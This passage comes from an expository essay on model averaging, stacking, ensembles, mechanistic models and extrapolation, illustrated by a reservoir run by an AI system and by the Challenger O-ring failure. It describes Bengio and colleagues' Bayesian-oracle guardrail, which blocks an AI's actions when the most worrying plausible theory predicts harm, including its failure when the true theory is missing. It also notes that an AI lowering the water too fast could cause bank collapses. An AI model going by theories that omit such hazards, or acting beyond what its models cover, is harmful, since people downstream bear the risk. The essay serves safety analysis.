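$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tilde y \mid M_k, y)\,p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)$$

Here p(M_k) is the model's prior weight, and p(y | M_k) is its marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset under the model, averaged over the prior for its parameters.

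With much data, nearly all the weight ends up on one model. For two models without free parameters, the log of the odds between them is a sum over the observations:

$$\log\frac{p(M_j\mid y)}{p(M_k\mid y)} = \log\frac{p(M_j)}{p(M_k)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid M_j)}{p(y_i\mid M_k)}$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches D_k − D_j, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution p_t:

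$$D_k = \int p_t(y)\,\log\frac{p_t(y)}{p(y\mid M_k)}\,dy$$

The odds in favour of the model with the smaller divergence therefore grow roughly as e^{n(D_k − D_j)}, even if that model is false. The divergence weights each outcome by how often it happens, so the odds favour the model closest to the true distribution where the data lie.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8, so all are wrong. As the sample grows, the weight on the candidate with mean 3 tends to one. The log odds of mean 3 over mean 4 equal the sample size times (3.5 minus the sample average). For 100 observations that is 10 nats on average, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. In about one in six samples of that size, the sample average exceeds 3.5 and the odds favour mean 4 instead,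 often strongly.

At the reservoir, this behaviour can eliminate the lake for a reason unrelated to floods. Suppose the engineers have two models, one of which omits the lake and is right about ordinary days. The other includes the lake with the correct probability, but it uses rainfall from a neighbouring valley and puts the median inflow at 2.1 million cubic metres instead of 2 million. The wrong median lowers the second model's log score by about 0.0048 nats a day, or 17 nats in ten years, so a flood-free decade would typically cut its odds by a factor of tens of millions.

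Even with unlimited data, including hundreds of floods, the weight would still concentrate on the model without the lake. Each outburst flood counts heavily against that model, but floods are so rare that omitting them lowers its average log score by only about 0.001 nats a day.

### Stacking

Stacking drops the idea that a weight is the probability of a model being true. The analyst fits every model separately and then chooses the weights that give the mixture the best leave-one-out score:

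$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Earlier versions combined single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended the method to whole distributions and compared it with model averaging.

In the example with eight normal candidates, stacking can mix the two nearest ones, with roughly 0.6 of the weight on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4. The mixture is a little too wide, but it scores only about 0.01 nats per observation below the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the single candidate that averaging picks. Yao and colleagues found stacking better on the log score except in extremely small samples.

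They also added copies of the candidate with mean 4 to the list. Each copy has its own prior weight, so model averaging gave that candidate more total weight and made worse predictions. Stacking's predictions did not change, because the copies do not make any new mixtures possible.

Another comparison used regressions with 15 predictors, all of which affected the outcome. When each candidate contained only one predictor, so that no candidate was true, stacking had the best log score at nearly every sample size from 5 to 200. Model averaging beat selecting a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample size grew.

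When the candidate models used the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, the model with all 15 was true. Almost every method found it in large samples, but model averaging did not, although it is meant for this M-closed setting. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the vague priors on the coefficients. If an estimate lies between −1 and 1, widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted predictions but divides the model's weight by about 10.

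Stacking has weaknesses too. It was unstable in very small samples, and Yao and colleagues found their leave-one-out approximation poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Le and Clarke prove that in M-complete problems, the weights that minimise the leave-one-out loss also minimise the expected loss under the analyst's beliefs as the sample grows. The proof doesn't carry over to M-open problems, which they define as having no true distribution for the average to converge to. They add that when no candidate is true, the weights describe a choice of prediction and not a degree of belief. An engineer therefore can't read a stacking weight of 0.1 as a 10% chance that the lake exists.

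Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, recommend running posterior predictive checks on the stacked mixture, because a good overall score can hide poor predictions for a subgroup. They ran these checks for reading ability in an international survey of school pupils.

### Programs that a language model writes

Writing even one probabilistic program for a world model takes effort, so one option is to have a language model write hundreds and combine them. Large Language Bayes does this from a plain-English description, using Bayesian model averaging to set the weights. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the averaging with stacking because the generated programs probably don't include the true model.

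A language model was asked for 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks: predicting the expected annual losses of American counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. The programs were fitted to 20 counties, and combinations of them were tested on 10 others. Higher scores are better.

| Hazard | Largest weights, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
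|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Averaging had put almost all the weight on one program after only 20 observations. Nold and colleagues describe such certainty as rare in practice, but it may become common when there are many candidates that differ widely in quality.

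The test scores are nearly equal, so ten counties are not enough to show that the more even weights are better. Bhide and colleagues accept that their weights may not reflect the true uncertainty, and that the result depends on the quality and diversity of the programs. One language model wrote all the programs from one description. If neither the description nor the model's tendencies suggest a natural dam upstream, every program may omit it, and neither weighting method can add it.

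### A lake with 1% of the weight

Suppose now that the engineers do have a correct model of the lake. Before they look at the inflow record, they give it a weight of 1%, and they give the other 99% to the fitted model. Ten flood-free years multiply the odds by 0.69, so the weight of the lake model falls to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.69}{0.01\times 0.69+0.99}\approx 0.007$$

The averaged probability of an outburst flood is 0.007 × 1/10,000, or about 7 in 10 million a day. That is 0.025% a year, compared with 3.6% if the lake is there. Only the factor of 0.69 in this reduction comes from the record, and the rest comes from the prior. The last column of the table adds the fitted model's probability that ordinary weather brings more than 20 million cubic metres in a day.

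| Prior weight of the lake model | After ten flood-free years | Daily risk of an outburst flood | Yearly risk of more than 20 million m³ in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 7 in 1,000,000 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 7 in 10,000,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 7 in 100,000,000 | 0.08% |

The specification allows 0.1%. From the same data, an engineer who started at 10% would conclude that the dam does not meet the specification, one who started at 0.1% would conclude that it does, and one who started at 1% would be almost exactly at the limit.

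If 1 in 100 comparable valleys has such a lake, and the engineers know nothing more about theirs, the averaged figure of 0.025% is a reasonable estimate of the yearly risk from outburst floods. But the 1 in 100 would have to come from a survey of valleys, since the inflow record gives almost no information about it. If the record did contain an outburst flood, the prior would hardly matter, because one such day would raise the weight of the lake model from 1% to over 99%.

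Stacking does worse here than averaging. On a flood-free record, the lake model gives every day a density lower by a factor of 0.9999, so a mixture that gives it weight w scores

$$n\log(1-0.0001\,w)$$

nats relative to the fitted model alone. The best choice is w = 0, which removes the lake completely. Bhide and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the stacking weights close to the averaging weights. With a penalty strength of 1, the lake model would keep about 0.5%, but that figure again comes from the prior.

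### Ensembles and disagreement

Neural networks have too many parameters for exact averaging, so engineers often train several networks and compare them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. If member m predicts a mean μ_m(x) and a variance σ²_m(x) for input x, and μ(x) is the average of the M means, the total variance splits into two parts:

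$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The first part is the noise that the members predict in the data. The second is the disagreement among their predictions, which engineers use as a measure of what the networks haven't learned. An AI system could switch to a cautious plan whenever this disagreement exceeds a threshold.

The warning works only if the members give different answers where they are wrong. Suppose the engineers fit ten copies of their inflow model to random resamples of the flood-free record. The copies' estimates of the yearly chance of exceeding 20 million would scatter by about a quarter around 0.08%, and none would come near 3.6%. All ten assume the same shape and are fit to data without floods, so they agree on a wrong answer. If one of the ten included the lake, its estimate would differ from the others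 by a factor of nearly 50, but an engineer would have had to think of the lake to include it.

Ensembles of neural networks have the same problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement among ensemble members involves no explicit comparison of a new input with the training inputs. Engineers have to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

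*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the members of an ensemble can agree when the evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that an event is nearly certain or that it is nearly impossible. In an ideal ensemble, half the members would predict each, and their disagreement would show that the evidence doesn't settle the question. But a forecast of 50% has the best expected log score, so consistent training leads every member to it and the disagreement disappears. When training doesn't determine the prediction, the members differ only because of their random starting weights. The size of the spread then depends on a setting the engineer chose, and it can be too large or too small by any factor.

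Averaging independently trained networks gains little for some kinds of network. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, on eight datasets. The independently trained networks made very similar predictions. In classification tasks, the ensemble gave the test data less than 1% more likelihood than a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. The gain was no larger on inputs unlike the training data.

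A five-member ensemble used to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network scored worse than a forecast that was the same for every road. The ensemble's predicted uncertainty was low nearly everywhere. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, scored best.

Disagreement can still be useful close to the data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined DreamerV3, an AI system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Ensemble disagreement ranked the model's errors near the training data, but the ranking got worse farther away. A score that accounted for distance from the training data did worse than disagreement alone at ranking errors on new groups of test cases.

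### Bayesian networks under changed inputs

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that proper Bayesian averaging could make neural networks less reliable when conditions changed, although it was commonly assumed at the time to make them more cautious and so more reliable. On ordinary photographs, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

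"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" traces the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The weights attached to them are multiplied by zero in every training image, so they don't affect the likelihood. If their prior is independent of the other weights, their posterior equals their prior, and the Bayesian neural network draws them at random from it. When a new image has noise in its corners, these random weights disturb the predictions. Conventional training pushes unused weights to zero, so the noise has no effect through them. Deep ensembles do better because each member is trained conventionally.

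The same lemma applies to the lake model. If the engineers don't know how much water an outburst flood would bring, they need a prior for its size. Nothing in a flood-free record depends on that size, so their posterior for it is the same as their prior, whether the record is ten years long or a hundred.

Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in many tests, though they still did worse than conventional training on images with altered contrast. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) reports that a method called ShiftMatch did considerably better than both that prior and plain deep ensembles. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the new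 input, so the stated uncertainty can change when an input differs from the training data. This doesn't help when the inputs show no sign of change, as when a natural dam fails without warning in the reservoir example.

### Bounding harm by the most worrying plausible theory

Averaging models can hide a correct minority view. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which every member's theory fits the data but only one theory is true. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member with the true theory may be outvoted. They suggest relying instead on the most worrying theory that is still plausible, and they prove that under certain conditions its estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

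Their guardrail checks each action before an AI system takes it:

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives for the proposed action.
4. Reject the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior weight, and δ the chance of failure that the designers accept. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action x:

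$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}\ \Pr(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight. When the true theory generates the data, this reciprocal never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP(τ*), which is more than α. In that case the true theory always passes the second step, because combined weights never exceed one.

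At the reservoir, the lake model has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so α must be below 0.0005. After ten flood-free years the lake model's weight is 0.007, so the guardrail keeps it and gives a yearly risk of 3.6%, compared with 0.10% from averaging. The engineers would have to change the AI's plan. The guardrail would drop the lake model only after about 82 years without a flood. If the lake model is true, the probability of going that long without a flood is 5%, which matches δ.

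The designers must choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true theory. If they set α to 0.01, the guardrail immediately drops the lake model and the bound falls back to the fitted model's 0.08%. A guarantee that covers every model in a set, without weights, would not need α, but the set would still have to include the lake model.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed process. It bounds the risk using the single theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The bound holds once there is enough data, but they don't specify how much. With a 1% prior, the fitted model has the larger product from the first day until the first outburst flood, so the bound would understate the risk throughout that period.

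Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions and the game ended in an explosion if the reward went above a threshold. When α was small, the guardrails rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, they rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. For large α, they usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The prior gave each of 1,024 theories the same weight, so 95% confidence would require α below about 1 in 20,000, which is in the cautious range. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit excessive caution as an open problem.

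### When the true theory has no weight

The theorem requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. The game met this requirement because its list contained every possible theory. If the engineers have never thought of the lake, the lake theory has a prior weight of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. No positive α then satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no bound. The guardrail would still produce a number, which at the reservoir would be 0.08%.

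A nearly true theory may not be enough either. The lake model with the median 5% too high would lose so much weight in ten ordinary years that the guardrail would drop it, even with α at 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence from the true theory. The divergence measures fit to the data as a whole, so these theories can be badly wrong about harm. They list finding bounds that work with partial explanations as an open problem. Such bounds might remove the need for one theory that describes everything correctly.

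The later work still has this dependence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over theories and favours simple theories that fit the data. When the record contains no floods, the preference for simplicity favours a model of the valley without the lake, because that model is shorter to describe.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, and use its estimates of harm to block dangerous outputs. Under stated assumptions, their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor that underestimates harm in the coordinated way a dangerous plan would need.

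They measure safety against the posterior, not the true process. They say the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that whether it recognises the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". A Predictor that matched the engineers' posterior exactly would estimate the yearly risk from the lake at 0.025% if the lake's prior weight had been 1%, and at zero if that weight had been zero.

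## Mechanistic and phenomenological models beyond the data

Weighting methods can only choose among the models they are given. The reservoir engineers could instead develop one better model, a simulation of how rain becomes river flow, and hope it stays accurate for storms larger than any in their record.

### Two kinds of model, usually mixed

Their lognormal curve is a phenomenological model, meaning it reproduces the pattern of daily inflows without representing the processes that produce them. The extreme-value curves are also phenomenological, which is why the same formula works for rain, heat and floods. A mechanistic model is built from the processes thought to produce the outcome.

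In a classic example from astronomy, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits in the seventeenth century as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and this phenomenological model predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses mechanistically, by a force between masses. His laws gave the same orbits and also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses did not cover.

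Most working models combine mechanistic and phenomenological parts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that the physical weather model behind a standard archive of past weather uses grid cells about 31 km wide and approximate formulas for smaller processes. Even Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that physicists had to measure. That constant is the same for every planet, but a term tuned to one river or one grid may hold only there.

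A simple simulator for the reservoir shows the mixture. Suppose 450 square kilometres of land drain into it, so that one millimetre of water over that area is 0.45 million cubic metres. The river carries a steady 2 million cubic metres a day, and rain adds to it. The soil absorbs 80% of the rain until the day's total reaches a capacity S, and everything beyond S runs off. For P millimetres of rain, the inflow in millions of cubic metres is

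$$Q = 2 + 0.45\,R, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 0.2\,P & \text{if } P \le S \\ 0.2\,S + (P-S) & \text{if } P > S \end{cases}$$

The formula combines the physical rule that water which isn't absorbed must go somewhere with the number 0.2, which the engineers chose to make the output match the gauge. If the wettest day in ten years brought 100 mm of rain, the formula gives an inflow of 11 million cubic metres, about the largest ordinary inflow in the record.

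### The case for trusting mechanism

One argument for extrapolating with a mechanistic model is that engineers can test its parts separately. In a laboratory, they can measure how fast water passes through a gate, or how much load a sample of debris bears before it slips, without waiting for a flood.

Its parameters also have meanings outside the model. S is the amount of water the soil can hold, which someone can measure by digging pits on the hillside, whereas the standard deviation of the log inflow has to be estimated from inflow records.

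The argument that matters most for an AI system concerns intervention. Suppose the human operators always lowered the reservoir when forecasters predicted heavy rain. A curve fitted to their records would associate bad forecasts with low water, and it would go wrong as soon as the AI stopped opening the gates early. A water balance does not depend on who is operating the gates:

$$\text{volume tomorrow} = \text{volume today} + \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$$

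Physical laws can also limit an extrapolation. After one lake outburst, a single extreme-value curve gave a huge estimate for the 1,000-year flood. Engineers who know about the lake can reject that estimate because the lake cannot release more water than it holds.

### Where mechanism fails

All of this assumes that the model includes the important mechanisms. The rain-and-soil simulator does not include a lake, so it cannot predict the collapse of the natural dam at any value of S. More detail about soil would improve its forecasts of ordinary days but would not fix this omission.

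A correct law can mislead in the same way if it leaves out a quantity that matters. In the Sikkim disaster, the flood eroded more than five times its own volume of sediment on its way down the valley. Water was conserved throughout, but an engineer who used conservation of water to cap the total volume of material reaching the dam would have set the cap far too low.

The fitted terms are another weakness, because they may change with conditions that were constant in the record. If a wildfire left the ground able to absorb only half the rain, the 0.2 in the formula would become 0.5. A 100 mm storm would then bring 24.5 million cubic metres instead of 11 million, and the dam would overflow even though the engineers had already seen storms of that size.

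An AI can cause such a change itself. If it lowered the water faster than any human operator had, the wet banks might slide into the reservoir. The water balance would still hold, but the reservoir would have less room than the model assumed.

### Many settings that fit equally well

Even when a simulator has the right structure, the data may not determine its parameters. Hydrologists use the term equifinality when many parameter settings reproduce the observations about equally well. In the reservoir simulator, every value of S from 100 mm upwards gives identical predictions for all 3,650 days, because no storm in the record exceeded 100 mm.

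| Soil capacity S | Inflow from a 100 mm storm (million m³) | Inflow from a 180 mm storm (million m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 11 | 43 |
| 150 mm | 11 | 29 |
| 200 mm | 11 | 18 |

The dam can cope with 20 million. It is safe from a 180 mm storm only if S is 175 mm or more. The record shows only that S is at least 100 mm, so it can't tell us whether that storm would overwhelm the dam.

The mechanistic model has an advantage here because the engineers now know what to measure. But the measurement is difficult, because each pit gives the capacity at only one spot, perhaps deep soil on the valley floor or a thin layer on a ridge, while the simulator needs a single value that makes the whole valley behave correctly. Many hydrological parameters are averages of this kind, so it is tempting to tune them against the gauge, but the gauge data cannot determine this one.

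A related problem has the name sloppiness. A sloppy model's output depends strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on others. Suppose the river falls after a storm as water drains from two underground stores, at rates k₁ and k₂ per week:

$$y(t) = e^{-k_1 t} + e^{-k_2 t} \approx 2 - (k_1+k_2)\,t + \tfrac12\,(k_1^2+k_2^2)\,t^2$$

Measurements from the first few days determine the sum of the two rates well but constrain the individual rates poorly. The flow after half a week differs by only 3% between rates of 1 and 1 per week and rates of 0.5 and 1.5, which a river gauge could easily miss. After five weeks, it differs by a factor of six.

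Sloppiness does not harm a prediction that depends only on the well-determined combinations of parameters. For example, the engineers can forecast next week's flow without knowing the separate rates. But a limit on how low the reservoir may fall in a long drought depends on the slower rate alone, which the data barely constrain. The engineers need to check which of these cases their specification resembles, because they can't determine this from a good overall fit.

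### The Challenger's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. That morning was much colder than at any earlier launch, so the decision to fly required extrapolating from past launches. Both mechanistic and phenomenological models are relevant to that decision.

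Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed each joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains how the seal worked. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket widened the gap that the rings had to close, but it was also supposed to push the rings into the gap before it opened far. If the rings moved too late, gas could blow past and burn them.

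The statistical evidence came from 23 earlier flights with six such joints each, or 138 joints. Seven of the joints had shown erosion of the main O-ring. The coldest of the 23 flights had a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for Challenger's joints was 31°F (−1°C).

After the accident, a committee reviewing NASA's risk methods fitted a logistic regression to this record, as a worked example in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. A logistic regression makes the logarithm of the odds a straight line. With p as the chance of erosion in one joint, t as its temperature in Fahrenheit, and the leak-test pressure in use at the time, the result was

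$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 8.3 - 0.17\,t$$

At 31°F this gives p = 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. This wide interval still depends on the logistic shape holding 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Other shapes fit the flights nearly as well. The table shows how far the log-likelihood of each of three temperature-only curves falls below the best.

| Curve | Shortfall in log-likelihood | Chance of erosion per joint at 31°F |
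|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 96% |
| One rate below 65°F, another above | 0.25 | 21% |
| Same rate at every temperature | 5.6 | 5% |

The data count heavily against the flat curve, with a likelihood ratio of about 270 to 1. They cannot separate the other two, which disagree by a factor of more than four about the launch. (Someone choosing the 65°F step would have done so after seeing the data, which flatters it a little.)

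The answer also depends on what counts as damage. The table of flights in Simonoff (1999) also includes two joints from a flight at 75°F where gas had got past the ring without eroding it. A logistic curve fitted to the counts in this table gives an 82% probability of damage at 31°F.

Erosion was not yet disaster, because a second ring stood behind the main one. The National Academies committee multiplied the chances along the chain, using the earlier flights for the rate at which gas passed an eroded main ring (0.292) and the rate at which it then eroded the second ring (0.286). The last link, the chance λ that an eroded second ring would fail, had never happened:

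$$\Pr(\text{one joint fails}) = 0.95 \times 0.292 \times 0.286 \times \lambda \approx 0.079\,\lambda$$

$$\Pr(\text{any of six joints fails}) = 1-(1-0.079\,\lambda)^6$$

If λ is 0.25, the committee's illustrative value, the chance of a failed joint was 11% at the flight's temperature of 31°F and would have been less than 2% at 60°F. If λ is 1, the chance at 31°F is 39%. Even with λ fixed at 0.25, the committee's 90% interval ran from 1% to about 12%. Engineers would have had to supply λ from their knowledge of the joint, and they disagreed. The official hazard list did not classify the second ring as a backup, but NASA's managers and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, still treated it as one.

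The physics of rubber provided evidence that the flights could not. An O-ring has to spring back into shape to follow the gap that opens within the first second, and cold rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol's engineers had measured this in March 1985, ten months before the launch. One of them reports in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* that rings lost contact with the sealing surface for several seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

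Those tests don't directly show how many joints would erode at 31°F, but they give a reason to expect that joints keep getting worse as the temperature falls below 65°F. On the coldest earlier flight, two of six joints had eroded. If the risk only rises as the temperature falls, the natural estimate for 31°F is at least one in three, which rules out the curves that give 21% or 5%. Six joints are a small sample, so even this lower bound is rough.

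The rubber tests could also have been read as too pessimistic, because they implied trouble at 75°F, where most joints had sealed, presumably because gas pressure pushed the rings into place. The Rogers Commission heard that in tests after the accident, rings as cold as −10°F sealed against ignition pressure when the gap stayed still. An engineer who had seen only that result might have concluded that cold was harmless. The danger came from cold combined with a moving gap, so tests of either condition alone could miss it.

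Physical knowledge was also incomplete. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives gives the temperature of the failed joint, calculated after the accident, as 16°F. This was well below the forecast of 31°F, partly because the liquid hydrogen tank had drawn heat out of the joint overnight through a metal strut. NASA measured the temperature at which this rubber turns glassy as between 12°F and 0°F (−11°C and −18°C). The joint was therefore within about 4°F of a change in the material that data from between 53°F and 81°F could not have shown.

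On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its experience. Its representative later told the Rogers Commission that the data on temperature were not conclusive, but that the conditions were "far from our experience base". NASA asked for a reassessment, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Like anyone whose model was fitted to data from other conditions, the engineers could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and the decision went against them partly because they were asked to prove it.

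### Did a network trained on orbits learn gravity?

A neural network trained only to predict might in principle learn the mechanism, as physicists did from Kepler's ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this for gravity.

Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, which is nearly perfect by the standard of cross-validation.

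Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion is determined by its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned these laws should use the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, trained the network further on each, and examined its predictions for inputs outside that dataset. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

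They also asked for the force itself. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. In a larger version, with 10,000 solar systems, they ran a symbolic regression on its predictions, which is a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Two of them were

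$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

In the first, the force does not weaken with distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true state, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

The five odd "laws" may describe the network's errors rather than rules it follows, because this kind of search returns some formula for any set of poor predictions. The comparison model's task was also easier, since it started from the state, while the transformer had to work the state out from positions. The experiment did not test the network on orbits under unfamiliar conditions, such as a passing star. It does show that the network predicted held-out data almost perfectly without learning a usable version of the law that generated every data point.

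Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason by studying networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks chose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. Their reconstructions of the board were often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move but had lost some of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe the same defect in world models that learn to predict reward.

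Learned weather models raise a similar suspicion because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the same kind of network can be trained to "forecast" the past skillfully, which physical simulation cannot do.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that the failure persisted even with 20 billion training tokens, the small units into which the positions were divided, and treats its cause as an open question. Vafa and colleagues report that a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravitation, but its designers had built part of the mechanism, his laws of motion, into its structure.

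### Can anyone verify a simulator?

Some philosophers and earth scientists are more sceptical and hold that nobody can verify a simulator of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Verification is possible in a closed system, such as a piece of arithmetic, where everything relevant is specified. But a river valley is an open system, since water, debris and people enter it from outside the model, and nobody can measure all of its properties.

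A simulator can match the data and still be wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose 20% of the rain runs off, but the engineers' rain gauge catches only 80% of the rain. When they tune the simulator, they will set runoff to 25% of the measured rain, and the output will match the river exactly. If someone later replaces the gauge with an accurate one, the simulator will overstate the runoff by a quarter, although neither the valley nor the equations have changed.

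On this view, a probability from a simulator describes the simulator. Applying it to the valley requires a judgement about how far the simulator differs from the valley, and more runs of the program cannot provide that judgement. Calling the dam "verified" after a successful safety proof blurs the distinction between simulator and valley.

The usual reply is that the standard is too strict. People sensibly drive over bridges that nobody has verified in this sense. An engineer needs a model that is adequate for one purpose, and evidence can support its adequacy to varying degrees. Gelman and Shalizi take much the same view of predictive checks.

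Defenders of simulators add that laboratories can make parts of an open system nearly closed. The gates obey the same hydraulics in a tank as in the dam. This argument is good for the gates but weaker for the assembled system, as the shuttle investigation found. Most of its tests used laboratory or reduced-scale equipment, one fixture was much stiffer than a real booster, and the Rogers Commission reported considerable uncertainty in applying some of the results at full scale.

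The scepticism also applies to every model of the valley, including the lognormal curve, so it gives no reason to prefer the curve. If anything, it slightly favours the simulator, because people can inspect a simulator's assumptions.

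## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is the largest current test of whether models that learn from data extrapolate as well as models built from physical laws. Both kinds forecast the same weather every day, and the outcome is known within days. Several research groups have compared them on events that broke local records.

### Physical and learned forecasts

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations of motion to predict later states. Most studies use physical forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its single high-resolution run, called HRES, has grid cells about 9 km wide. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts, called members, from slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 members predict temperatures above 40 °C, the ensemble probability of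 that event is 20%.

A learned forecast replaces the physical equations with a neural network. Engineers train the network on about 40 years of ERA5, an archive that combines past observations with a physical model, to predict the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead. Feeding each output back into the network extends the forecast to ten days or more. The whole forecast takes minutes on one graphics processor, and the best networks now often beat physical models on average scores.

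*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the most successful networks still rely on physical models for their training data, their starting states and the data used to judge them. A more accurate forecast from a network therefore doesn't show that forecasters could do without physical models.

Most of these studies define a record locally. For each grid cell and calendar month, they find the highest temperature in ERA5 over a fixed period, such as 1979 to 2017, and count any later value above it as a heat record. A mild January day in Siberia can therefore break a heat record. They define cold and wind records the same way.

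### Evidence against learned models

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by removing storms from the training data. They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

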